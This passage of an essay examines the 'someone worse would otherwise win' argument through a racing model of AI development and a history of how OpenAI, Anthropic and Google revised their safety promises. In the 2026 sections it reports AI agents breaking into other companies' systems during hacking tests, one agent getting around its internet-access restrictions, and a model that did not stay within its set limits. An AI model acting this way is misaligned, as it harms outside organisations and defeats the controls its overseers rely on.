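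Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Such an agent might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A utilitarian wouldn't do that, and neither would an agent that wanted the galaxy for paperclips. Good agents may also refuse to lie, stop to consider whether they are making a mistake, spend effort on keeping their values stable, or have fragile humans to protect.

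Small disadvantages take a long time to matter. If a group holds 60% of the world's resources and its competitors grow 1% faster each year, its share will fall to about 36% after one century and 1% after five centuries. That decline is alarming for a civilisation, but it is too slow to affect an election in November, so a candidate can't use it to justify his deal with the ward boss.

There are also reasons to think that good values need not lose. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks it about 80% likely that defending territory in space will be easier than attacking it, so that releasing locusts would reduce the future's value by only about a fifth. Carlsmith says that locusts would still have to be highly intelligent, and that they might be conscious and cooperative if those traits are useful. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla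 in water but loses to it on land. In ordinary politics and business, people who keep their word can often get credit, allies and staff on better terms than people who don't, but only if others can tell which people keep their word.

The strategy-stealing assumption has another weakness when applied to people, whose values often change when they live by their rivals' methods. In the strategy it describes, a utilitarian does everything the paperclip agent does for years, then uses the resulting power for utilitarian ends. An official who plans to speak out once she has enough influence is following the same strategy, which works only if she keeps all of her original values in the meantime.

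### A race with one more runner

Copying a rival's methods can also make the contest more dangerous for everyone. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this in *Racing to the precipice* (2016) with a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a caution level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus caution wins, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals its own s. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and when e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

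Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and all are equally cautious. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team adds a little caution δ, it gains δ/n, because its caution matters only if it wins. But its chance of winning falls by δ/μ, and losing to a safe rival instead of winning safely costs it es. The gain and the loss balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{ne}$$

and teams are fully cautious if this comes to 1 or more. The table shows the chance of disaster when enmity is at its maximum of 1.

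| Teams | Skill varies little (μ = 1) | Skill varies more (μ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

An extra team raises the risk of disaster here even though it is no more reckless than the others. Each team is now less likely to win, so its caution is less likely to prevent a disaster, and every team is less careful. Skill lowers the risk because a team that may be well ahead can be careful and still win.

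The risk can increase when each team learns its own skill. With two teams, it rises from 50% to 67% when μ and enmity (e) are both 1, because a team that finds out it is weak compensates by taking risks. More competitors don't always increase the danger. If teams know their own skill and enmity is only 0.1, adding a third team lowers the risk slightly, from about 39% to 37.5%, because the best of three teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two.

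These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. In the model, the winner takes everything, being cautious always slows a competitor down, and nobody can make an agreement. Still, a founder who wants to join a race to make it safer has to show why her case is different.

She may answer that one more team hardly matters when there are already ten. In the first column of the table, an eleventh team would raise the risk by less than one percentage point. Glover addresses this kind of excuse with an example in which a hundred armed bandits each steal a villager's lunch. A week later, troubled by conscience, they come back, and each takes one bean from each of a hundred bowls. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but each bowl holds a hundred beans, so the village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the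 harm to every villager. A student quoted in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), notes from an ethics class, replied that a tiny share of harm may not be enough to make an act wrong. That is a fair point about a driver adding to the smog in Los Angeles, but a hundredth of a disaster that kills millions is still tens of thousands of deaths.

### When entering pays

A founder may still be right to enter if she is much better than whoever would otherwise win. Suppose a rival is going to win a race, and his retained share by our values is 0.2. The chance of avoiding disaster is 90%. If we stay out, the expected worth of the outcome is

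$$0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$$

Our own share would be 0.6. If we enter, we have a 10% chance of winning, but the extra competition lowers everyone's chance of avoiding disaster to 85%. The expected worth is now

$$0.85 \times (0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2) = 0.204$$

so we should enter. But suppose we can stay competitive only by working for the same customers and skipping the same tests as the rival, and this halves our share to 0.3. The expected worth is then

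$$0.85 \times (0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.2) = 0.1785$$

which is slightly worse than if we had stayed at home. We would still be better than the rival, by half as much again, but not by enough to make up for the added danger.

Let p be our chance of winning, and let A and B be the chances of avoiding disaster without us and with us. As long as R is positive, entering pays if

$$\frac{S}{R} > 1 + \frac{A - B}{pB}$$

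With these numbers the right-hand side is about 1.59, so we have to keep a share of at least 0.32. The required share is higher for outsiders. With only a 2% chance of winning and the same added danger, we would need a share of 0.79, and our original 0.6 would not be enough. A well-meaning competitor who has little chance of winning is likely to do more harm than good by making everyone else hurry.

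A contender who gives up values to improve her chances also loses more than she may think. Her winning adds only the difference between her share and the rival's. If the rival's share is 0.2 and hers falls from 0.6 to 0.3, that difference falls from 0.4 to 0.1, a loss of three quarters. To make up for it, her chance of winning would have to rise from 10% to 40%, even if the extra speed added no further danger.

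The rival may change too. If he responds to us by dropping some of his own standards, and his share falls from 0.2 to below about 0.17, entering is no longer worthwhile even if we keep all of our 0.6. He is still the most likely winner, so a small change in him matters more than a large one in us. He could also improve. If our example, or the customers we take from him, raised his share to 0.25, the expected worth of entering would be about 0.24. A contender who hopes for this should be able to name something the rival has already improved because of her.

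### Why contenders overrate the difference

This reply depends on a comparison that the contender makes herself, and she is badly placed to make it. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* attributes the excuse's appeal partly to wishful thinking and self-interest. People mostly use it when they would gain from the dubious act or lose by refusing it. George would get a salary, and Walzer's candidate would get an office. The candidate hesitates partly because he can't tell whether he is tempted for the sake of the campaign or for his own.

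She also judges herself by her intentions and the rival by his conduct. Both have skipped tests, but she knows that she regrets it and can't see whether he does. In an essay on people who want power for good ends, Carlsmith suggests that we may distrust power-seekers partly because the power wouldn't be ours.

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied a related mistake in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). People chose whether to enter a market in which only the highest-ranked entrants would make money. More people entered when skill decided the ranking than when chance did, and the most entered when they had volunteered knowing that the game would reward skill. They seemed to forget that everyone else had volunteered for the same reason. The experiment measured people's confidence that they would win rather than their confidence that they were good, but a founder who thinks her team is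 unusually careful may similarly forget that her rivals also recruited people who care about being careful.

Even if nobody is biased, the people who enter will tend to be the ones who overestimated the benefit. Suppose joining a race would do slight harm, and ten founders judge this independently, each with a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The chance that at least one joins is 89%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. A founder who finds that nine sensible people have declined the same opportunity should take that as evidence against her own estimate.

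Two rivals can each correctly give the other a share of 0.2, because each measures by its own values. But if each claims to be more honest than the other, or more careful, at least one of them is wrong, and an outsider who has worked with both may know which.

The most dangerous error is getting the sign of R wrong. If the contender thinks the rival's share is −0.2, she ranks his safe victory below the disaster, which counts as zero. Raising the risk of disaster then looks like an improvement to her, even if she has no chance of winning. People at war sometimes reason this way about their enemies, and they aren't always wrong. But she should want much better evidence for a negative R than for a small positive one, because a negative R removes her main reason to be careful.

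One way to check her motives is to imagine that an ally with the same values and the same chances offers to run in her place. If she only wants to keep the rival out, she should be nearly as pleased to see the ally win. If she starts listing the ally's faults, she probably also wants something else.

### What an agreement changes

The argument assumes the rival's behaviour is fixed, but rivals can sometimes bargain. If we enter the race in the example and both sides agree to keep the precautions they would have taken without competition, the chance of avoiding disaster returns to 90%, and the expected worth rises from 0.204 to 0.216. The rival also benefits from the extra safety.

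An agreement can also make losing less bad. In the racing model, if two teams don't know their skill and both μ and enmity are 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. If the teams promise to share the winnings and this lowers enmity to 0.5, both teams are fully cautious and the risk falls to zero. If each team knows its own skill, the same promise lowers the risk only from 67% to 56%. A team will believe the promise only if the winner can't easily break it after the race, when the loser has no threat left to make.

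Real agreements have worked best where each side could count what the other had. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleships, which are hard to hide, in a ratio of 5:5:3, and they scrapped ships to comply. But the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the navies built those instead. At the end of 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave. The agreement had slowed an expensive race for over ten years without ending the rivalry.

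Carlsmith is hopeful about bargains to slow a race when all sides would prefer a slower one, but these can't work with someone who wants the race itself. He compares trying to cooperate with such an agent to trying to cooperate with a leopard. The alternative is to prevent that kind of competitor from arising or growing too strong, which takes a great deal of control. Alexander wanted a "Gardener" over the whole universe to protect human values, and Carlsmith notes that Alexander accepted a substantial risk of getting Stalin instead. Whoever held that position would have more power than anyone in history and no remaining rivals to be compared with.

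Offering an agreement is useful even when it might fail, because the response is evidence of a contender's motives. A contender who says she cuts corners only because her rival does should welcome a deal that stops both of them, if she can check that he is keeping it. She may have a good reason to refuse a particular offer, such as that it would freeze the rival's lead, but then she can propose other terms. If she never finds any terms acceptable, the rival was probably not her only reason for cutting corners.

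## How AI companies' commitments changed as they grew

OpenAI and Anthropic both began with a version of the argument that someone worse would otherwise win. Their founders expected others to build very powerful AI whether or not they did so themselves, and they wanted enough influence over it to make it safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publicly promised to hold back in certain ways, and all three later dropped or rewrote some of those promises.

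We learn little about a company's values from a promise until keeping it means giving up money, position or speed. So it makes sense to ask, for every episode, whether the company gave up any of these for something it said it valued. If it didn't, its leaders may have come to care less, which is value drift. They may have learned something that made the promise look like a mistake. Or they may have cared as much as ever but believed that rivals would overtake them if they kept the promise.

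### OpenAI's early promises

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world.

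In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a much more unusual promise, to stop competing with and start helping any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and it was worried that the last stage of building AGI would turn into a race with no time for safety. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was, so it could avoid ever helping one without breaking the promise.

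The Charter also contains OpenAI's case for seeking power. OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocating safety alone wouldn't be enough. It also expected to need substantial resources.

OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, so it announced a company, controlled by its nonprofit, that could take investors' money (OpenAI, 2019). It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for those in the first round, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed an agreement that OpenAI's Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Board members with a stake couldn't vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

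In March 2019, OpenAI had about 100 employees. It said it was working only on new technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make a return once it had built safe AGI. In June 2020, it launched its first commercial product, which gave other companies access to its language model GPT-3.

Competition does not easily explain that change. Google had far more money than OpenAI, but the journalist Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* (2025) that neither Google nor anyone else was prepared to spend on this scale until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If she is right, competition explains OpenAI's later changes much better than its early ones. The early ones fit a simpler account, in which computing cost more than the founders had expected and donors weren't going to pay for it. The founders would then have learned how much money it took to stay in front, but not that commercial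 pressure is harmless.

OpenAI had publicly promised openness, but in 2023 it published almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. In a January 2016 email to Musk, which OpenAI later released, its research director Ilya Sutskever wrote that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. So at least one founder had never valued openness in the way the public promise suggested. What looks like drift or learning may instead reflect a difference between the values a company announced and the ones it started with.

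### The board uses its power

The nonprofit's board tried to overrule the company's leadership in November 2023. It dismissed Altman, by then the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

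The directors were willing to risk OpenAI's survival. The New York Times reported that when executives warned them that the company might collapse, one director, Helen Toner, replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Her reply reflects the argument that power is worthless if gaining it means giving up one's values, and she was in a position to act on it. Reuters reported that the board also approached Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about merging the two companies, and that he declined. This may be the closest OpenAI has come to doing what its Charter describes, although the directors acted because they had stopped trusting Altman, not because Anthropic was about to build AGI. A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board found that concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products hadn't caused it.

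The 2019 structure had worked on paper, since the board had the right to do what it did. But the chief executive's power depended on the support of the staff and Microsoft, who made up what selectorate theory calls his winning coalition. The board controlled a legal entity that would have been nearly worthless without either.

### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI then tried to remove the nonprofit's control altogether. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by campaigners who opposed the plan, describes the December 2024 proposal as an ordinary public benefit corporation alongside an entirely separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit.

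The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected to OpenAI's plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after their prompting, and the nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, a rule that the California Department of Justice (2025) also secured. The nonprofit's safety committee, whose chair can't sit on the company's board, can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

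These safeguards are stronger than those at most companies, but they aren't evidence of what OpenAI's leaders value, because OpenAI had proposed something else and accepted them when two states could have taken it to court. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the board's chair, says the company made several changes after its discussions with the states and that the changes made it better.

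Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is illusory, because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try in 2023, which is a partial counterexample but hardly makes his worry less reasonable. The new arrangement requires only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, and they don't have to be in place until a year after the restructuring.

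The deal let OpenAI raise money on normal terms. It lifted long-standing limits on the company's capital and gave Microsoft a 27% stake worth about $135 billion (Fortune, 2025). The nonprofit received a stake of roughly 26%, which Taylor valued at about $130 billion, and would receive more if the company's value passed a certain milestone. Returns are no longer capped, and all shareholders now share proportionally in any increase in value, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

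Whether the nonprofit got a good price depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let V be the total value that the company eventually creates for its owners, and let C be the most that investors and employees could have received under the caps. Leaving out the extra shares and any later dilution, the nonprofit would get

$$\text{before: } \max(V-C,\,0) \qquad\qquad \text{after: } 0.26\,V$$

The new arrangement pays the nonprofit more as long as the company's total value, V, is less than about 1.35 times C, the capped amount owed to investors. If the company makes just enough to pay its investors in full, the nonprofit used to get nothing and now gets about a quarter. But in 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed. The cap was designed for that outcome, in which the nonprofit now loses most of what it would have received. If V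 is ten times C, its part falls from 9C to 2.6C. The company could reply that V would have been much smaller with the caps in place. A $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank in 2025 could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

The cap also had a second purpose besides income. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had defended it as a way to keep the company from trying to capture value without limit, which could tempt it to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. Removing the cap brought that temptation back. If OpenAI had learned that the temptation was never serious, one would expect an explanation, but Taylor's announcement doesn't give one.

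By the break-even formula, OpenAI still looks like an enormous success. Taylor says the nonprofit will begin with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI. Even if we count nothing else as serving the original purpose, that is 25 times the $1 billion donors pledged in 2015. The trade looks bad only if H, the harm done on the way, is very large. Many critics think it is, because they believe OpenAI started the race that its own Charter warned about. Anyone who thinks this race has raised the chance of a global catastrophe by even one percentage point won't think $25 billion makes up for it. So people can agree on every fact about OpenAI's structure and still disagree strongly about whether its founders made a good trade.

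### What the courts decided

Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and now has a competing AI company, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit purpose. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and send $150 billion to a charitable trust. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to reject his claims because he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

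The jurors never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises, although the verdict is sometimes taken as clearing the company. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the verdict form told them to skip that question if they found that the deadline for suing had passed. The argument about the deadline was about when a gradual change becomes a breach. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, Musk said the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the profit caps. OpenAI pointed to the for-profit company it had set up openly in 2019. A donor who waits to sue until the change is undeniable may miss the deadline.

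Musk said he would appeal. The rest of that case concerns competition law, as does a separate suit by his companies in Texas. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that a judge has set the Texas trial for 15 March 2027. Neither the remaining claims nor the Texas suit is likely to settle what OpenAI's founding purpose obliged it to do.

### A missing word and a missing promise

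Journalists have paid a lot of attention to OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that OpenAI cut the statement in 2024 to a single sentence that doesn't mention safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the deletion to the restructuring. The founding announcement also originally said that AI should be spread as widely "as is possible safely", according to the copy in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and a quotation in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), but OpenAI's own page now has only "as possible".

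The removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement is weaker evidence than it seems. The sentence that remained in 2024 is almost identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, which didn't contain "safely" either, and OpenAI would have given up nothing by keeping the word.

The promise to stop competing matters more, because OpenAI could lose everything by keeping it. In April, Altman set out five new principles in *Our principles* (2026), and the promise isn't among them. Delaware's conditions require the company to use the Charter's principles, and Altman didn't withdraw any of them, so Euronews (2026) went a little too far in concluding that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Altman also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he doesn't say what would trigger this cooperation or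 promise to let anyone else win.

OpenAI could give a good reason for leaving the clause out. In 2018 it seems to have imagined a single project close to success. Several companies are now advancing within months of each other, so helping one of them might only make the race closer for the rest. Altman gives a similar example of learning when he says that OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2 turned out to be misplaced. But he gives no reason for leaving out the clause, even though he promises in the same document to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. He also acknowledges there that the company is a much larger force in the world than it was.

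Altman had written on his blog earlier that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is for nobody to have the ring. On this view, OpenAI should spread the technology as widely as it can. The position is coherent and close to what the founders said in 2015. It is also very convenient for a company that sells the technology, so we can't infer from OpenAI's sales whether its leaders believe it.

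### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI did slow some of its work in 2026. In July, a large group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. On 20 September another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, the company then said it would "pause all other training" and any testing or use of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests.

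Shelving a flagship model is expensive, and Reuters reported that same week that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The decision therefore passes the test better than anything else OpenAI has done since 2023. It is less clear evidence of the company's values, because a company that cared only about money might have paused too. OpenAI's agents had attacked another business, a senator had opened an investigation, and few customers want a model that ignores its instructions. OpenAI had also begun releasing the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, two days after placing it at the most dangerous level on its own scale for hacking ability, although it withheld the most dangerous capabilities from ordinary users.

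A pause over a danger that hadn't yet embarrassed anyone, or that would mostly harm outsiders, would be better evidence. It would also help to know who decided on the delay. If the safety committee had ordered it against the wishes of the company's executives, Weissman would have his first example of the nonprofit imposing its values.

### Anthropic's early restraint

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Amodei has since said they believed that AI models would keep improving with more computing power and that this made safety work essential. Amodei has also said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you can pursue your own.

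Hao reports that at OpenAI, Amodei argued for scaling up language models as fast as possible while delaying their release, so that there would be time to make them safe before others caught up. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when colleagues thought a few dozen was a lot. Anthropic's founders did not leave OpenAI out of a wish for everyone to go slowly, which is relevant to any accusation that the company drifted into a race.

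Anthropic made some fairly clear statements about restraint when it was young. One of its leaders said in an early interview that the company shouldn't race ahead or build much bigger models than other organisations did, and should build only what its safety research needed. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic promised to act as though AI might prove extremely hard to make safe until it had good evidence otherwise, and to sound the alarm if AI did prove that hard.

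Anthropic also acted on this once, which put it at a considerable disadvantage. It had trained the first version of its model Claude by the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for research instead of releasing it. It knew it was giving something up, though it couldn't have known how much. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became a household name. Anthropic released Claude the following March and spent years catching up.

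Anthropic's early restraint about releasing leading models didn't last. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed after talking to Amodei that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, understood him to mean that Anthropic would build leading models for research and release only second-best ones. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat its rivals on most of the common tests, and it has pushed the frontier regularly since then. Some employees said afterwards that holding back had been a general aim at the time, never a commitment.

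They may be right, but nobody outside Anthropic can check, because the company hadn't published any such policy. The impression was therefore useful to Anthropic, which could reassure worried investors and recruits without binding itself. If Amodei changed his mind for good reasons, such as finding that governments listen only to companies with leading models, he could have told the people he had reassured. Not telling them is what one would expect from somebody who wanted to avoid the argument, though it doesn't prove that he had drifted.

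### The trust and the scaling policy

One of Anthropic's two safeguards against its own future behaviour is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company who gained the power to choose some of its directors and eventually most of them. The trust is meant to prevent what happened to OpenAI's board by giving outsiders influence gradually and with investors' knowledge. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent. Critics also say that the agreement with investors is secret, so it is unclear whether directors chosen by the trust could dismiss the chief executive, and that one of these directors, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, has no visible record of concern about catastrophic risks. The trust hasn't publicly overruled management, so it is not known whether it could prevail in a dispute.

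Investors can also influence a company without having any votes. In a 2025 memo to staff about taking money from Gulf states, which Wired obtained, Amodei admitted that investors who might contribute to later rounds would gain some soft power. The housing charity had the same problem with its foundation. Amodei's solution relied mostly on willpower. Anthropic would find out how much it could raise without accepting conditions, and hold firm if anyone asked for them.

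The other safeguard was the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, in which Anthropic set out levels of danger for its models and the protections each level required. The company said it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its protections could handle. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, and to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below.

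Over the next two years, Anthropic removed the promise to plan for a pause, without mentioning it in the policy's list of changes. It removed the promise about tests in October 2024 and acknowledged this only in the list of changes to a later version. In May 2025, a week before releasing its first model under level 3, it relaxed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against theft by employees with access to the systems running the model. Keeping the original standard might have delayed the release, so Anthropic plainly failed to put its commitment ahead of speed. But it applied level 3 to that model as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed it, and accepted the extra expense.

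Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the central promise to pause development whenever protections were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would now do so only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. The company promised instead to report regularly to the public on risks and to publish a plan for improving safety. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. The company also said it had become harder to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that it had hoped governments and other developers would adopt similar rules, which had mostly not happened.

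Those last two reasons reflect things Anthropic had really learned, and it gave them openly, which it hadn't done with its earlier changes. But the central reason was competition, and Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause that applies only when no rival is close behind requires a pause only when the company has little to lose by pausing.

### The dispute with the defence department

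Two days later Anthropic turned down the United States defence department, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without a human. Its contract was worth up to $200 million, and the department also threatened to name it a supply-chain risk. That label is normally meant for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and it could have driven away every customer that did business with the military. Amodei said on 26 February that the company could not in good conscience agree. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department carried out its threat. Anthropic sued in March, and the early court rulings were mixed.

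Anthropic's refusal passes the test more clearly than any other decision in either company's history. Anthropic knew in advance what it could lose, an adversary was saying so in public, and giving way would have been easy to defend. The refusal didn't ruin the company. Reuters reported that its annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and some customers may have liked it more for having refused. But the test is about the loss Anthropic risked when it decided, not how things turned out.

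There are reasons not to conclude too much from Anthropic's refusal to back down. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons largely because current AI isn't reliable enough for them, so Anthropic could drop that limit as the technology improves. Some of its staff, who are its scarcest resource and care about these limits, might have left if it had backed down. The department also had other suppliers. OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours and said the agreement included similar limits.

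In the same week, Anthropic dropped one promise and kept another at great expense. One explanation is that keeping the two promises would have required different sacrifices. Refusing the department put money at risk, but Anthropic would still have had a leading model. Pausing would have meant falling behind, and Anthropic's leaders believe they can do good only if the company stays among the leading developers. If this explanation is right, they will give up money for their values, but not their position. This is also the silent official's policy, although Anthropic did object and she keeps her post by never objecting.

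### What Anthropic has done with its influence

Critics also complain about how Anthropic has treated regulation. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that the government should require tests of powerful models before their release. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to adopt safety plans and let the state sue them over unsafe practices before any disaster. Anthropic asked for amendments that removed most of this, and wanted the law to punish companies mainly for causing catastrophes. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, and that it had found many ambiguities in its own policy when it first applied it. After getting most of the changes, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but didn't formally endorse it. The governor vetoed the bill. The next year Anthropic endorsed a milder bill, based on transparency,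 which passed.

Anthropic used some of its reputation to weaken SB 1047, although people who joined the company to make AI safer wanted it to use that reputation to get strong laws passed. Its conduct looks worse compared with its own testimony than with the position of OpenAI, which opposed the bill outright, and both comparisons are fair.

Both companies also made departing employees promise not to criticise them. OpenAI ended the practice in May 2024, after journalists revealed it. Two months later, Oliver Habryka revealed that Anthropic had similar agreements, which employees weren't allowed to mention. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, replied that such agreements conflicted with the company's mission, that some had been unclear, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce them. Habryka called the claim about unclear wording a lie, and a former employee, Neel Nanda, confirmed that his own agreement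 had been explicit. Releasing everyone in 2021 would have done Anthropic very little harm, so this is one of the harder episodes to explain by competition.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic paused some of its work after embarrassing accidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic said in a post at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

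On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what others did, but left the other two steps to be agreed with others. ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Critics had long asked what would lead Anthropic to sound the alarm it had promised in 2023, and this was at least a prominent public warning. It did not amount to a pause, and Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days later.

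### Google and weapons

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. That October it withdrew from bidding for a military cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the required certifications. The contract would have brought in at most about $1 billion a year, less than 1% of Google's revenue, so the promise wasn't tested very hard. Google removed the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two of its senior executives, said there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. They may have learned something from the war in Ukraine, lost interest in the promise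 once the protests had died down, or noticed that rivals were winning military contracts. Their values would be easier to judge if Google had said which weapons it would still refuse to build.

### Telling the explanations apart

For the four largest changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, each explanation is plausible enough that a supporter or a critic could hold it sincerely.

| Change | Drift | Learning | Competition | What would help to decide |
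|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes the profit cap | Leaders and staff came to want the larger returns | The cap scared off money without making anyone safer | Investors would have funded rivals instead | Whether any investor offered enough money with the cap in place |
| OpenAI leaves out its promise to step aside | It no longer wants anyone else to get there first | No single project will be clearly ahead near the end | Helping one rival would let another win | Whether it would accept a new trigger, written by someone else |
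| Anthropic releases leading models | Selling Claude became the aim | Only leading companies can influence the rules | It needed revenue to pay for computing | Internal memos from before March 2024, set beside what it told investors |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | It came to value its position for its own sake | Nobody can measure the thresholds well | Rivals would not have stopped | What it does with a clear lead, or when rivals offer to stop |

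Most of this evidence is private, but some is public. OpenAI's first restructuring plan, which would have removed the nonprofit's control, suggests that competition isn't the whole explanation. Investors may have insisted on normal shares, but the plan that OpenAI eventually carried out gave them normal shares and left the nonprofit in control. So OpenAI didn't need to remove that control to raise the money, though it may have thought it did. A company that has learned something usually wants to explain it, so the changes made quietly (the promise to step aside, the early edits to the scaling policy) look more like drift than version 3.0 of the policy does.

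Nearly all the changes also suited the company. As with an official's changes of mind, the inconvenient choices are more informative. Anthropic's were its refusal in February 2026 and the year it held Claude back. OpenAI's was the model it shelved, leaving aside the concessions that the attorneys general forced it to make. This record is better than one would expect from companies that had stopped caring altogether, but it falls short of what their founding documents suggested.

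When a contender blames her rivals for her own choices, the usual test is whether she will accept a deal that binds them as well as her. Anthropic and OpenAI may soon face that test. Both chief executives have said that frontier AI development needs to be paced, and evaluators embedded in each company could check whether it was keeping to a limit on training.

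## People who seek influence over AI

Some of the people most afraid of AI work for the companies that build it. They want to influence how the technology turns out, and a job at Anthropic or OpenAI lets them do that more than almost any other job would. It also gives them shares, colleagues who mostly agree with each other, and reasons to avoid discussing certain things in public.

### Joining Anthropic

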